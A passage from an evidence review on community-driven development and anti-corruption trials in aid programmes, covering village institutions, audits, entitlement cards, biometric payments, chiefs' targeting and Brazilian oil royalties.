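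It is also unclear whether the effect had grown, as the objection predicts. The 2016 survey did not interview households, so it covered fewer measures than the earlier one. When the researchers compared only the measures they had collected in the same way both times, the effect was 0.086 in 2009 and 0.065 in 2016. Anderson and Magruder reanalyzed the 2009 data with more sensitive statistical methods and found some small early gains that the original study had missed. Most likely, GoBifo improved village institutions slightly from the start and the improvement lasted.

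The Ebola epidemic of 2014 provided a harder test, because the government asked villages to make their own rules and report suspected cases. Programme villages were 4 percentage points more likely to have made rules about Ebola, but 91% of comparison villages had also done so. Residents of programme villages knew no more about the disease than those in comparison villages, and the combined effect on knowledge and action could have been due to chance.

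The one comparable follow-up elsewhere was less favourable. Mvukiyehe and van der Windt's *Assessing the Longer Term Impact of Community-Driven Development Programs* followed up on Tuungane's villages eight years after the programme began. According to Casey and colleagues, it found that some of the infrastructure had survived, but found no lasting effect on services, living standards, the inclusion of marginalised groups or local institutions.

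Effects could still appear over several decades, and no trial can rule that out. But a fund that pays for facilitators in the hope of weakening local elites would be relying on an effect that two long follow-ups did not find. It should also be careful about whose predictions it trusts. Before the 2016 data were analysed, 126 experts forecast the results. Policymakers in Sierra Leone expected an effect on institutions of about 0.25, nearly four times the measured effect, while 11 of the 23 academics expected exactly zero. The average forecast for infrastructure was almost right.

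### Whether to go around the leaders

If CDD leaves chiefs in charge of the committees, a fund could give the work to someone else. India's experience suggests that this can change decisions, because spending moved towards what women and members of disadvantaged castes wanted after the country reserved village council seats for them. Casey and colleagues point out that these seats came with real power over a state budget, whereas CDD only encourages villages to include people and doesn't challenge the elite directly.

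The argument against bypassing leaders is that they are often the most capable people available. A chief can organise labour for a road, settle a quarrel over its route and get an official to answer his letters. Leaving him out wastes these abilities and may turn him against the project. But the project may need different skills.

*Skill versus Voice in Local Development* (Casey, Glennerster and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in the GoBifo villages and their comparison group. In 2016, the district governments held a competition for 20 grants of $2,500 each. To enter, a village had to submit a three-page proposal with a budget and a timetable, and 98% of the villages did.

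The researchers visited every village and asked a public meeting to nominate five people, other than the chief, who had the skills to prepare a proposal. The nominees and the chief then took a private written test on reading, arithmetic, project experience and the cost of building a small concrete floor. The best nominee usually outscored the chief, by 1.7 standard deviations on average.

Next, a lottery on a tablet computer decided, in front of the whole village, whether to recommend the best-scoring nominee or the headman to lead the application. Staff wrote that person's name at the top of the form. The recommendation wasn't binding, and the village could ignore it once the researchers had left. Half of the recommended nominees also got their travel costs paid for a one-day course in planning and budgeting.

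Many villages followed the advice. Where the lottery favoured the nominee, the top scorer had the most say over the choice of project in 49% of villages and the headman in 18%. Where it favoured the headman, he had the most say in 71% and the top scorer in 3%.

Among villages that had not been in GoBifo, recommending the nominee raised the quality of the proposal by about 0.4 standard deviations and the chance of winning a grant by 10 percentage points. Across all villages, the training improved quality by roughly another 0.3 standard deviations. GoBifo had no detectable effect on proposals, although chiefs in its villages were somewhat less likely to choose the project themselves (51% of villages, compared with 64% of those outside the program). GoBifo's facilitation and management cost $5,325 per village in the first phase alone, while the test and the training together cost $299.

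The researchers conclude that chiefs left to themselves hold on to work that others would do better, even when this costs the village money. That may be true, but the experiment isn't a clean test of it. In the villages without a recommended nominee, staff publicly wrote the chief's name on the form, which would have made it awkward for him to step aside. Those chiefs also weren't told who had scored highest. That matters less, because half of the nominees scored at least 60 points, twice the average chief's score. A chief who picked a nominee at random would probably have chosen someone who scored higher than he did.

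The gain to the villages is also less certain than the gain in quality. The extra chance of a grant was worth about $255 per village, slightly less than the $299 it cost. Since there were only 20 grants, a village that won with a better proposal took the money from another village. The country benefits only if better proposals lead to better projects, and there is little evidence on this. When researchers inspected the 20 winning projects in 2018, 70% were working, and those led by nominees were not clearly better or worse than those led by chiefs. Only four of the winning projects were led by chiefs, and those four chiefs had scored well above the average chief, so the comparison is not good evidence on whether ordinary chiefs are better than nominees at getting things built.

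Local leaders are better at some tasks than others. In Kananga, chiefs' knowledge of local households raised tax revenue. In Sierra Leone, where only 35% of chiefs had any formal education, chiefs were worse than their neighbours at writing a budget. A fund could therefore ask the chief which villagers have had a bad harvest and have someone with more schooling keep the accounts. Evidence from the Afghan food aid suggests that the fund would then have to tell the village exactly who does what.

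Bypassing the chief doesn't necessarily give power to people who lacked it. Although one nominee in four was a woman, nearly all the top scorers were men. They were about 20 years younger than the chiefs, nearly all had been to school, and they were more likely to be teachers than farmers. The leader who falsified accounts in Platteau's Sahelian association was also a schoolteacher. A fund that has the best-educated villager keep its accounts needs to check them as carefully as it would a chief's.

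## Experiments on stopping leakage

GoBifo's accounts mostly matched what villagers had seen, but governments that distribute food and wages through local officials have often lost much more. In Indonesia, poor households received only about a third of the rice subsidy intended for them. In the Indian state of Bihar, surveyors could account for only 59 of every 100 households that official records listed as working on a public works scheme.

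Researchers have worked with both countries' governments on randomized trials of possible remedies. The trials tested giving recipients better information, sending in auditors, and changing how the money travelled or how people proved their identity. Most reduced theft by officials, but a few also delayed or reduced payments to people who were entitled to them.

### Cards that show what a household can claim

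Indonesia's rice programme, known as Raskin, allowed the poorest 30% of households to buy 15 kilograms of rice a month at about a fifth of the market price. *Tangible Information and Citizen Empowerment* (Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues, 2018) explains that the village head usually appointed someone to fetch the rice, sell it to households and send their payments to the government, which rarely checked. On average, households on the official list bought 5.3 kilograms a month instead of 15 and paid 42% more than the official price. Of the households not on the list, 63% also bought some of the rice.

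Officials had some valid excuses. The government didn't cover the cost of transporting the rice, and its list of eligible households, based on a proxy means test, left out some poor families. But villagers couldn't tell how much of the higher price covered transport and how much the officials kept. Only 30% of the households on the list knew they were on it.

In 2012 the government mailed cards to listed households in 378 villages chosen by lottery from 572. Each card showed the household's names and its right to buy 15 kilograms a month. In the other 194 villages, only the officials received the list and the rules, and they were told to display the list.

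Listed households received 26% more subsidy in the card villages, mainly because they bought an extra 1.25 kilograms of rice a month. Households off the list received no less in total, so the extra must have come from rice that used to go missing. The researchers compared each village's allocation with the amount that households reported buying, and estimated that the cards reduced the missing rice by 33% to 58%, with a wide margin of error around both figures. Eighteen months later, listed households in the card villages were still receiving about 14% more subsidy than those in other villages.

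Over those 18 months, households gained more than seven times what the cards cost. But most of the subsidy still didn't reach the listed households. The cards raised the share they received from 32% of what the government intended to about 41%.

The government varied the cards to find out which details mattered. In about half of the card villages, the card also showed the official price, and the gain was roughly twice as large, although the difference was only borderline significant. In another random half, staff put up posters listing the recipients and played an announcement over the mosque loudspeaker. This cost about $1.40 per listed household and also doubled the gain.

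Village heads could block the cards. In most rural areas the post office relies on local leaders to find people's homes, and only 15% of the households that got a card received it from a postal worker. Facilitators who visited some villages found the cards still in a drawer in the head's office. Households were also less likely to receive cards in areas that seemed more corrupt to begin with, where people needed them most. A fund could avoid this by sending the same information to recipients' phones, but only for people who have phones.

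### Why knowledge changed the bargain

Banerjee and colleagues explain the effect of the cards as a bargain between the village head and each household. The head offers the household part of its benefit, X, and keeps the rest. The household can accept, or it can complain to a higher authority, which costs it C in time and trouble. It isn't sure what it can claim, so it considers the chance that it is eligible, p, and the benefit it would expect if it were, B. In simplified form:

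complain if (p × B) − C > X

Suppose a household has a right to $8 a month, but believes the benefit is $6 and that it has only a 50% chance of being on the list. If complaining costs $1, then complaining is worth 0.5 × 6 − 1, or $2, to the household, so the head can offer $2 and keep $6. Once the household has a card showing that it is eligible for $8, complaining is worth $7, and the head has to offer at least that much.

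In the model, better information can also backfire. Households that expect more will complain more, which makes the head less likely to win re-election. A head who expects to lose office soon has less reason to limit what he steals now. The government was worried about this, so in half of the card villages it sent cards only to the poorest tenth of households, which made it easier for the head to satisfy everyone who knew the rules. Households that got cards gained just as much in these villages as in the others, and listed households that didn't get them gained nothing, so holding back information had no benefit.

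Other results support the bargaining explanation. Village leaders reported protests in about 18% of surveys in the card villages, compared with 11% in the other villages. When the card showed the official price, officials sold listed households more rice but barely lowered the price they charged. If they had feared a government inspection, they would probably have charged the correct price. One village head elsewhere in Indonesia, interviewed after the government sent cards nationwide, said he used to ask a village meeting each year to approve his plan for sharing out the rice. After the cards arrived, he said, the listed households refused to agree, and he had to give them the full 15 kilograms.

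The effect of the posters and the loudspeaker fits this explanation too. In the villages with public announcements, people were more likely to believe that their neighbours had also seen the list. That makes it safer to object, because a head can't punish forty families as easily as one. Platteau argued that villagers rarely report a patron they depend on, and public information may weaken that dependence a little by letting them act together.

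Information doesn't always reduce leakage. Banerjee and colleagues cite an Indian study in which researchers showed a 25-minute film about rights under the public works scheme in 40 villages. People learned more about the scheme, but it made no difference to what they received. One possible reason is that the film described everyone's rights, while an Indonesian household could show a card with its own name on it. Another is that an Indian villager who wants work needs an official to organise a project, whereas the Indonesian rice was already in the village.

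A village head might also have been taking rice from listed households to help poor families that the list had missed, but the researchers found no sign that the cards hurt these families.

### Auditing village roads

Leakage is harder for households to detect in road building than in rice distribution, because they can weigh their rice but can't easily tell how much gravel is under a road. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied 608 villages on the Indonesian island of Java that were about to surface a dirt road under a national community-driven development programme. A typical village received about $8,800, more than the village government spent in a normal year. An elected team bought the materials and hired workers. The team had to explain its spending to an open village meeting before it could draw the second and third instalments.

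Olken needed a measure of theft that didn't depend on the team's accounts. Engineers dug ten holes in each finished road to measure the layers of sand, rock and gravel, while surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. He then calculated:

share missing ≈ log(reported spending) − log(estimated actual spending)

Some sand blows off trucks even without theft, so he also built four short test roads with known quantities of material to measure normal losses. After correcting for these losses, he found that about 24% of spending was missing on average.

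Villages in the programme normally had about a 4% chance of an audit by a government agency. In randomly chosen areas, officials learned before construction began that auditors would certainly come and read out their findings at a village meeting. The share missing was 19.2% in those villages and 27.7% in the others. Most of Olken's estimates of the effect were close to eight percentage points, but the lowest, at about five points, could have been due to chance.

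The threat of an audit seems to have mattered more than any correction by the auditors. Some villages were audited both during and after construction, and others only afterwards, once the engineers had taken their measurements. Missing spending fell by about as much in both groups. Teams had been stealing by overstating quantities rather than prices, probably because anyone can check the price of a load of rock.

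Nearly a fifth of the money still went missing when an audit was certain. Auditors reported a problem in 90% of the villages they visited, but most involved paperwork, such as missing receipts or unwritten tenders, and village officials were rarely prosecuted. Village heads may have feared voters more than prosecution. Where the head faced an election within two years, Olken estimates that audits reduced the missing share to about 6%.

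A fund that relied only on audits could still do better by paying people directly. In the first case of the break-even table, the village committee was the better choice only if it diverted less than about 15% of the money, and the audited road teams lost more than that. But cash may be easier to protect than gravel, because each recipient knows how much she received.

### Jobs for relatives

Audits also changed who got work on the roads. Olken asked households whether they were related to village officials or to the head of the road project, and whether anyone in the household had worked on the road for pay. About 30% of all households had. Audits raised the likelihood of working on the road by eight percentage points more for officials' relatives than for other households, and by 14 points more for relatives of the project's head.

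Auditors checked the accounts and the road but not family ties, so officials who could no longer steal as much may have rewarded their families instead. An innocent explanation is that officials facing an audit hired people they trusted to work hard. Olken tested this by looking at villagers with many social ties, whom officials should also have trusted, and found no similar increase in hiring. Relatives were also more likely than other people with similar characteristics to have skilled jobs at higher wages. He considers this evidence suggestive rather than conclusive.

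If the relatives did real work for normal wages, the village lost much less than it would have through theft, though other families may have missed out on the jobs. Hiring relatives can also strengthen a leader's position. A fund that audits its accounts should also check who benefits from the spending, because officials may switch to benefiting in ways the auditors don't examine.

Even so, the audits were worth the money. Each one cost about $335, or $366 including the value of villagers' time, and reduced theft by about $468. Olken's fuller estimate of the net gain, which includes the benefit of longer-lasting roads, is around $250 per village. He warns that the results come from a single round of audits, and that officials might learn to bribe auditors who return every year.

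He also found that a larger share went missing where the budget per kilometre of road was larger. The lottery didn't set the budgets, but the result held when he used only budget differences that arose from how many villages were competing for the same pot of money. This is further evidence that leaders divert a larger share when they control more money.

### Asking villagers to do the checking

Olken also tested whether villagers could do the auditors' job. Villagers in Java consider it rude to go to a meeting without an invitation. The village head normally sends the invitations, so he can fill the room with his supporters. In some randomly chosen villages, staff gave out 300 or 500 invitations to each meeting about the road, enough for roughly every second household. In others they added an anonymous comment form for people to put in a sealed box, and the meeting included a summary of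 the comments.

Meeting attendance rose by about 40% in the villages that received only invitations, and nearly all the additional people were ordinary villagers rather than leaders. People were more likely to discuss corruption, but they rarely did anything about it. The share of money missing fell by only two or three percentage points, which could have been due to chance.

Invitations alone cut the missing share of the wage budget by 14 to 22 percentage points but didn't change the missing share of materials. A common way to steal wages was to persuade villagers to work for free and then charge the project for their labour. A villager who discovers this can demand his pay, so he has a good reason to attend the meeting and argue. Nobody has the same personal interest in a missing truckload of rock, although the whole village loses by it. Materials made up about two-thirds of the cost of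 the roads, so protecting wages did little to reduce the total amount missing.

The comment forms worked only when village officials had no part in handing them out. In villages where schoolchildren took the forms home, the missing share fell by five to nine percentage points, but it did not fall where neighbourhood heads distributed them. The forms returned through the heads were also more favourable to the project, even though more money was missing in those villages. The heads had probably given them to people likely to approve.

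Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, build on Olken's experiment and are more hopeful about monitoring by villagers. They find that the invitations and forms greatly reduced missing spending in villages without an audit but had no effect in villages with one. They argue that villagers make less effort when they expect professionals to do the checking. If so, a fund gains little by paying for both in the same village, and could instead audit some villages and rely on villagers in the rest.

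Payments to individual households are more like the wages in a road project than the gravel, because each recipient loses personally when some of the money is stolen. Olken expects villagers to monitor such benefits better than they monitor public goods, and the results of the Indonesian rice card experiment support this.

### Paying by fingerprint in Andhra Pradesh

India's rural employment scheme guarantees every rural household 100 days of paid manual work a year. In *Building State Capacity*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2016) studied a change in how the state of Andhra Pradesh paid these workers, as well as elderly, widowed and disabled people who received a small monthly pension.

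Under the old system, officials called field assistants recorded who had worked, and the government sent wages to post office accounts. Many workers, especially those who couldn't read, gave the field assistants their account books, and the assistants withdrew the cash and handed it out. Suppose a worker had earned 100 rupees. The assistant could report 150 and pay her 90, taking 50 rupees from the government and 10 from her. She would notice the missing 10 rupees but not the extra 50 he had claimed.

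The new system gave recipients a card linked to their fingerprints and a bank account. To make the payments, banks and their contractors hired a woman in each village, who was supposed to have finished secondary school and not be related to village officials. The recipient put her card into a machine, scanned a finger and received her cash and a printed receipt. The reform replaced one local intermediary with another, but the new one had no say over how much anyone had earned.

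A lottery decided which subdistricts changed first. The researchers compared 112 of these with 45 that waited more than two years. By the end, about half of all payments in the first group went to people with cards. Workers there earned 24% more from the scheme with no increase in government spending on it, so less money was going missing. They also spent 22 minutes less collecting each payment and received it six to ten days sooner.

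Leakage from the work scheme was an estimated 30.7% in areas still waiting for the change and 18% in areas that had made it. The estimate is imprecise because many households held several job cards, which made it hard to match official payments to the people who received them. The finding that workers earned more at no extra cost to the government is more certain. Leakage from the pensions started at only about 6% and fell by almost half.

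The cards mainly stopped officials from claiming wages in real people's names for work they hadn't done. The share of job cards with official payments but no money received fell by 8.4 percentage points, or about a third. Officials seem to have responded by organising more real work, since the share of households that had worked for the scheme rose by seven percentage points from 42%. Payments to invented households barely changed, because the government kept paying people without cards by hand and officials could still collect money for people who didn't exist.

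The same decision protected genuine recipients whose cards had failed or never arrived. The researchers found no sign that poor or vulnerable groups had lost out. At every level of earnings, households in the new system did at least as well as their counterparts in the old one. Some individuals may still have lost out, but more than 90% of recipients who had used the cards preferred them.

The new agents and the cards were introduced together, so the researchers tried to separate their effects. In villages that switched to the new agents, payments became faster for everyone, but leakage fell only among people with cards. The lottery didn't decide who got a card, so this comparison is less reliable than the main results. If it is right, having an agent nearby speeds up payments, but proof of identity is what reduces theft.

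The smartcards cost the government about $4 million for the work scheme and reduced the scheme's leakage by an estimated $38.5 million a year. But other governments may not be able to copy this. Local officials tried to influence who became an agent and to delay the project, which succeeded partly because senior officials gave it a great deal of attention. VoxDev's *Smartcards for smarter payments* also notes that Andhra Pradesh is better run than many Indian states.

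### Releasing money only for named workers in Bihar

*E-governance, Accountability, and Leakage in Public Programs* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2019) tested a reform in Bihar, a much poorer state with a weaker administration. The reform changed how money reached the village council, which organised the work and paid for it. Workers collected their wages as before.

Under the old rules, a council received an advance. Once it had spent the money, it certified the spending and requested more, without naming the workers. Two levels of officials above the council had to approve the request, which took about three months on average, and the workers' names often went into the public database months later. Under the new rules, the council received no advance for wages. It had to enter the workers' names and earnings, and the money then arrived automatically, without anyone's approval.

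Entering names early helps auditors because they can visit workers who still remember what they did. But removing the officials in the middle could have increased theft. Village heads told the researchers that these officials took bribes worth 21% to 30% of the scheme's spending. A village head who had to give his superiors $60 of every $100 he stole would keep all of it once they lost their hold over him, so he would have more reason to steal.

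The trial covered 195 blocks (subdistricts) with 33 million people, and 69 of the blocks adopted the new rules. Over seven months from September 2012, councils in those blocks spent 24% less. A survey of more than 9,000 households found no fall in how much people worked, and surveyors found as many finished and ongoing projects as in the other blocks. So the councils had been charging the government for work that never took place.

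The researchers looked for theft in two other ways. They matched the names in the scheme's records with a census of 34 million people, and estimated that the number of workers they couldn't confirm was 5% lower under the new rules. They also compared the declarations that officials have to make, and found that the median official in the reformed blocks declared 14% less wealth than elsewhere. Officials may hide some of what they own, but the researchers point out that lying in these declarations is an offence.

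The savings did not clearly raise workers' earnings from the scheme, and workers waited longer for their pay. In the last months of 2012, they waited about 70 days under the old rules and 46 days longer under the new ones. In early 2013, the gap was still 37 days. Council officials often had to travel to a block office to enter the names, and the bank let small payment requests pile up before processing them.

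The Andhra Pradesh and Bihar reforms both reduced theft from the same scheme, but only in Andhra Pradesh did the money go to workers, because officials there had to pay wages to someone who was physically present. In Bihar the government sent less money. A fund that reduces leakage should decide beforehand whether to return the savings to recipients, because nothing in the Bihar system did so.

Bihar's government ended the reform after seven months, under heavy pressure from the officials who ran the scheme. The only figures available at the time showed that spending had fallen and payments were late, so the officials could easily argue that the reform was destroying the programme. The household survey, which showed that work hadn't fallen, came too late to help. A fund should collect data from recipients from the start, or the officials it has stopped from stealing may persuade others that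 the programme is failing.

The national government later introduced a similar system across India, this time paying wages directly into workers' bank accounts. Banerjee and colleagues compared districts that adopted it earlier and later, and found that spending on wages fell by 19% and stayed lower for several years. The lasting drop makes it less likely that officials had found a new way to steal. However, the order of adoption was not set by lottery, and the researchers had much less information about whether workers lost out.

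### Replacing village rice with vouchers

Indonesia eventually replaced the rice that village officials handed out with electronic vouchers, which listed households could spend on rice and eggs at private shops. A lottery decided which of 105 districts would switch first. Banerjee, Hanna, Olken and others reported in 2023 that listed households in the voucher districts received 46% more assistance. Among the poorest 15% of households before the change, poverty fell by about 20%. Voucher recipients could also buy better rice.

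These gains came largely from ending village officials' custom of sharing the rice among many more families than the list allowed. A voucher on a household's own card is much harder to divide. Families that weren't on the list lost the portion that officials used to sell them. The change helped the poor overall because the list was reasonably accurate. If the list had been inaccurate, the change would have locked in its mistakes, since nobody in the village could have corrected them.

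### When a stricter check shuts people out

Andhra Pradesh kept paying people who didn't have cards. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar later studied a stricter system in Jharkhand, another Indian state, where households buy subsidised grain from licensed shops. In randomly chosen areas, the government required a household member to prove their identity at the shop, usually by scanning a fingerprint linked to India's national identity number.

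The fingerprint requirement alone did not reduce leakage. A fingerprint proves that the right person came to the shop, but not how much grain she took home. The requirement also made buying grain slightly more costly and troublesome for the average household, and households that hadn't previously registered an identity number received 10% less.

The government then began using the shops' electronic records to decide how much grain each dealer needed. Leakage fell sharply, but households also received less grain. A dealer who had already sold grain that should have been in his stock had less to give his customers, so they bore part of the loss from his earlier theft. The evidence for this second stage is weaker because it rests on changes over time rather than on the lottery.

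A fund that is considering a stricter check can compare the two effects:

change in what recipients get = (theft stopped × share passed on to recipients) − benefits that genuine recipients lose

Suppose leaders take a fifth of the $30,000 in the village example, so the 60 poorest households receive $400 each instead of $500. A fingerprint check halves the theft, which saves $3,000, but it also shuts out three households, which lose $1,200 in total. If the fund passes on all the savings to recipients, they gain $1,800 as a group. If it passes on nothing, as in Bihar, they lose $1,200. They break even when the fund passes on 40%.

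The total also doesn't show who bears the loss. Even if the fund passes on everything, the other 57 households gain only about $53 each, while three families lose $400 each. Those three may be among the neediest, such as families of old people whose fingerprints have worn away. A fund can reduce this harm by keeping another way to pay people who fail the check, as Andhra Pradesh did. This will let some false claims through, but the fund can limit them by investigating villages where unusually many people fail.

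### Theft and errors in the list

Most of these trials concern theft by officials and dealers. When an official adds an invented worker to a payroll to collect the money, the theft also creates an error in the list, which identity checks or a comparison with a census can catch. Neither method would detect a prosperous trader whom the formula had wrongly counted as poor, because he is a real person and his fingerprint matches. A card in his name also makes it easier for him to claim. A fund would have to deal with such mistakes when it selects recipients.

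The table lists what each measure did to leakage and who lost from it.

| Measure | Change in leakage | Who was harmed or excluded | Theft or list errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards showing rice entitlement, Indonesia | Missing rice fell by 33% to 58% | No group of households, on average | Theft by village officials |
| Certain audits of village roads, Indonesia | Missing spending was 19.2% instead of 27.7% | Possibly workers who lost jobs to officials' relatives | Theft by project teams |
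| Invitations to village meetings, Indonesia | No clear change overall, but missing wages fell by 14 to 22 points | No harm found | Theft by project teams |
| Fingerprint cards, Andhra Pradesh | Work scheme: 18% instead of 30.7% (imprecise); pensions: down by almost half | No group found; people without cards still got paid | Theft through overstated work; invented households remained |
| Wage money released only for named workers, Bihar | Spending fell by 24% with no fall in work | Workers, who waited 37 to 46 days longer for pay | Theft, partly through invented workers |
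| Electronic vouchers, Indonesia | Listed households received 46% more | Unlisted families that used to get a share | Mainly sharing beyond the list |
| Compulsory identity checks, Jharkhand | None at first; a large fall after later changes | Households without a registered identity number at first, and then recipients more widely | False claims and theft by dealers |

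## Observed programmes and windfalls: chiefs, local governments and aid agencies

Most of the trials involved small sums and ended within a few years. By contrast, the Brazilian town of Presidente Kennedy received 5.7 billion reais in oil royalties between 1999 and 2024, according to Inside Climate News' *Where's the Money Going?* That is nearly 390,000 reais (about $70,000) for each of its 14,600 or so residents. Researchers have to observe existing programmes and windfalls to learn what leaders do with sums this large over several elections or a chief's lifetime.

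No lottery decided who got the money or the power in these cases, so cause and effect are hard to separate. A district with a dominant chief may be poor because of him, or he may be dominant because the district was always poor and isolated. Researchers look for accidents that resemble a lottery, such as an oilfield that happens to lie off one town's coast, but the resemblance is closer in some cases than in others.

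### Chiefs who choose well in Malawi

Village chiefs in Malawi have few formal checks on their power. In the survey reported in *Decentralization and Efficiency of Subsidy Targeting* (Basurto, Dupas and Robinson, 2017), about 90% of chiefs had inherited the job, and only one mentioned ever having been suspended. The government paid chiefs about $6 a month and relied on them to choose who received subsidies. Official rules required a committee and an open meeting to decide who got farm subsidies, but 62% of chiefs said they decided alone.

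The researchers followed 1,559 households in 61 villages from 2011 to 2013, while chiefs were distributing two benefits. One was a voucher that let farmers buy a $40 bag of fertilizer for $1.70. The other was food aid worth about $72 per household after a drought in 2012. The researchers measured need by each household's spending per person on bought food, such as vegetables and meat. They compared the chiefs' choices with those a proxy means test would have produced.

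The chiefs favoured their relatives, who were 11 percentage points more likely than similar households to get food aid. But the relatives were about as poor as everyone else. Putting the Malawian figures into the formula that Alatas and colleagues used in Indonesia gives:

rise in recipients' average consumption ≈ 0.27 × 0.19 × 0.053 ≈ 0.003

Relatives made up 27% of households, were 19% more likely to be chosen and were about 5% better off. The average recipient was therefore only about 0.3% richer than without favouritism, almost the same difference as in Indonesia.

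The formula was slightly better than the chiefs at finding the poor. The chiefs missed needy households amounting to about 15% of the sample for each benefit, while the formula would have missed 10% for fertilizer and 14% for food. The comparison favours the formula, because the researchers assumed that officials would apply it perfectly with data about a year old. The chiefs also responded to recent misfortune. Households that had lost crops or cattle were eight percentage points more likely to get food aid.

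The chiefs' extra errors with fertilizer may have been partly deliberate. A chief who simply favours certain families should give them more food as well as more fertilizer. If he gives a family more fertilizer but not more food, he may think its land will use the fertilizer better. Basurto and colleagues found that farmers who reported larger harvest gains from fertilizer received more of it but no more food. A family whose gain was 2.7 times another's got about 6.5 kilograms more fertilizer under the chiefs than it would have under the formula. The average household received about 50 kilograms.

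This could help the poor indirectly, because villagers share what they grow. In the previous three months, 58% of households had received help from others in the village. But the evidence is fragile, because the researchers asked about gains only in 2014, after the farmers had received the fertilizer, and only in about a third of the households. When the researchers accounted for other household characteristics, the link between gains and fertilizer could also have been due to chance.

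The sample also left out households with bank accounts, so if chiefs gave vouchers to the richest families in the village, the researchers would have missed some of the worst errors.

Like the leaders in the Ethiopian trial, the Malawian chiefs spread benefits widely. Most households with a voucher shared it, usually on the chief's instructions. The proportion of households getting some subsidised inputs rose from 58% in 2008 to 81% in 2012. When researchers asked chiefs what they would do with extra vouchers, all but one said they would include more households.

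### Chiefs without rivals in Sierra Leone

In 1896 the British made paramount chiefs the sole local authority in the interior of Sierra Leone. A council of local notables elects each chiefdom's chief for life, and he must come from one of the "ruling families" that the British recognised. Some chiefdoms have one or two such families and others have eight or more. Acemoglu, Reed and Robinson (2013), in *Chiefs*, argue that a chief with many rival families has to govern better, because his family could lose the next election.

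They interviewed elders and oral historians in all 149 chiefdoms to count the families, then compared the counts with census and survey data. For literacy, they estimated that:

difference in literacy ≈ 0.051 × ln(families in one chiefdom ÷ families in the other)

The quarter of chiefdoms with the fewest families had 1.8 on average, and the quarter with the most had 7.7. The equation gives a difference in literacy between the two groups of 0.051 × ln(7.7 ÷ 1.8), or about seven percentage points, in a country where 37% of people could read. Because the equation uses the logarithm of the number of families, a second family makes much more difference than a ninth. Young children in the more competitive chiefdoms were also 13 percentage points less likely to have moderate or severe anaemia.

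People in chiefdoms with fewer ruling families were more likely to agree that the country needed more respect for authority, even though their chiefs tended to govern worse. They also went to more community meetings and did more unpaid work clearing roads. Meeting attendance differed by about 12 points between the two quarters.

Acemoglu and colleagues attribute this to the chiefs' control of land. A family that may need the chief's permission to farm has a reason to attend his meetings and stay on good terms with him. Once it has invested in that relationship, it also has something to lose if he loses power. One paramount chief told the researchers how voters in his area behaved: "if I say left they go left".

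Comparing chiefdoms by their number of families is less reliable than a lottery. The number often depended on accidents, such as whether a chief had a male heir. Chiefdoms with more families were no richer around 1900, judging by colonial tax records, but those records are missing for 42% of chiefdoms. Chiefdoms with more families were also slightly closer to the main towns and the old railway, though accounting for geography reduced the estimates for education only a little.

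### How both findings can be true

Basurto and colleagues compared a chief's decisions with the results of a formula, while Acemoglu and colleagues compared chiefs with one another after more than a century of rule over land, courts and taxes. A chief could hand out fertilizer sensibly and still discourage outsiders from investing in land they can't sell.

The chiefs' powers also differ. A village chief in Malawi can't levy taxes and has no direct control over public funds, whereas a paramount chief in Sierra Leone stands above village headmen and historically collected taxes. Malawian chiefs do allocate communal land, which is probably why their relatives had more land than other families.

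Chiefs who don't answer to voters may still care who is watching. In *Honor among Chiefs*, researchers gave 200 Malawian village chiefs iron roofing sheets to distribute, and added monitoring by donors, villagers and the state in turn. The paper reports that the chiefs responded to all three, although the monitors wanted different things. This suggests that the chiefs might have chosen recipients differently if the benefits had been more valuable or nobody had been watching.

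A fund could not rely on popularity to tell a good chief from a bad one. In a 2008–09 survey, 71% of Malawians wanted traditional leaders to have more influence, against an average of 50% across 19 African countries. In Sierra Leone, people in the least competitive chiefdoms respected authority more, but their children were less healthy.

### Oil money in Brazilian towns

Brazil's state-controlled oil company, Petrobras, pays close to 10% of the value of its output in royalties, and some of this goes to the towns that face its offshore fields. The rigs are miles out at sea and their supplies pass through a few large ports, so the oil industry affects most of these towns mainly through the money. Caselli and Michaels (2013), in *Do oil windfalls improve living standards?*, compared 31 coastal areas that had only offshore oil with 156 that had no oil. Before the oil discoveries, the two groups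 were similar once the researchers accounted for geography.

Town governments reported spending most of the extra money on public services. The table compares these reports with what Caselli and Michaels found in household surveys and official records.

| Budget item | Reported spending from each extra real | What surveys and records found |
|---|---|---|
| Housing and urban development | 18 centavos | More homes with rubbish collection, but also more people in slums |
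| Education | 14 centavos | No clear change in 2000; more teachers and classrooms by 2005 |
| Transport | 13 centavos | If anything, fewer kilometres of paved road |
| Health | 10 centavos | No clear change in hospitals or clinics |
| Payments to households | 5 centavos | No increase in poverty and unemployment benefits |

The gains in education disappeared when measured as changes over time rather than levels. Household incomes barely rose. People would be expected to move to the oil towns if life there had improved, but they did not.

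Caselli and Michaels call the gap "missing money" and suspect embezzlement. In a 2009 version of the paper, they used media and federal police reports to show that towns with very large oil output had more alleged illegal activity by mayors. But some of the money may have gone on wages. Monteiro and Ferraz (2011), in *Does Oil Make Leaders Unaccountable?*, found that towns with more royalties hired many more public employees without significantly improving education or health services. An auditor looking for theft would not flag a genuine salary, even if the employee did little work.

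Inside Climate News reports that nearly one person in four still lives on less than 218 reais ($40) a month in the 15 municipalities with the highest oil revenue per person. In Presidente Kennedy, royalties averaged about 1,250 reais a month per resident over 26 years, nearly six times that poverty line. Paying the royalties directly to residents would have left less for the hospital and other public buildings, but it would have lifted everyone out of poverty by this measure.

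### Bigger budgets and worse politicians

Federal transfers to Brazilian towns provide a cleaner test of whether larger budgets cause corruption. The amount a town receives rises in steps at fixed population thresholds, so a town just above a threshold gets noticeably more than one just below it, although the two are otherwise much alike. Brollo, Nannicini and colleagues (2012), in *The Political Resource Curse*, compared such towns using the federal government's random audits. Transfers that were 10% larger had these effects:

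- Auditors were 4.7 percentage points more likely to find corruption of any kind, and 7.3 points more likely to find severe violations.
- The share of challengers for mayor who had a college degree fell by 2.7 points.
- The sitting mayor's chance of re-election rose by 4 points.

Brollo and colleagues explain these results with a model in which voters see the public services they get but not what the mayor steals:

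services = competence × (budget − theft)

Voters judge the mayor's competence by comparing public services with the money they expect him to have spent on them. Suppose a mayor has $100,000 left after the theft that voters expect. If he steals another $10,000, services fall by 10%, and he looks 10% less competent. If he has $200,000, the same extra theft makes him look only 5% less competent. Extra theft is harder to notice when the budget is larger, so he steals more. A larger budget also makes politics more attractive to people with poor prospects elsewhere, who have less to lose if an auditor catches them. The mayor then faces weaker opponents and can steal even more.

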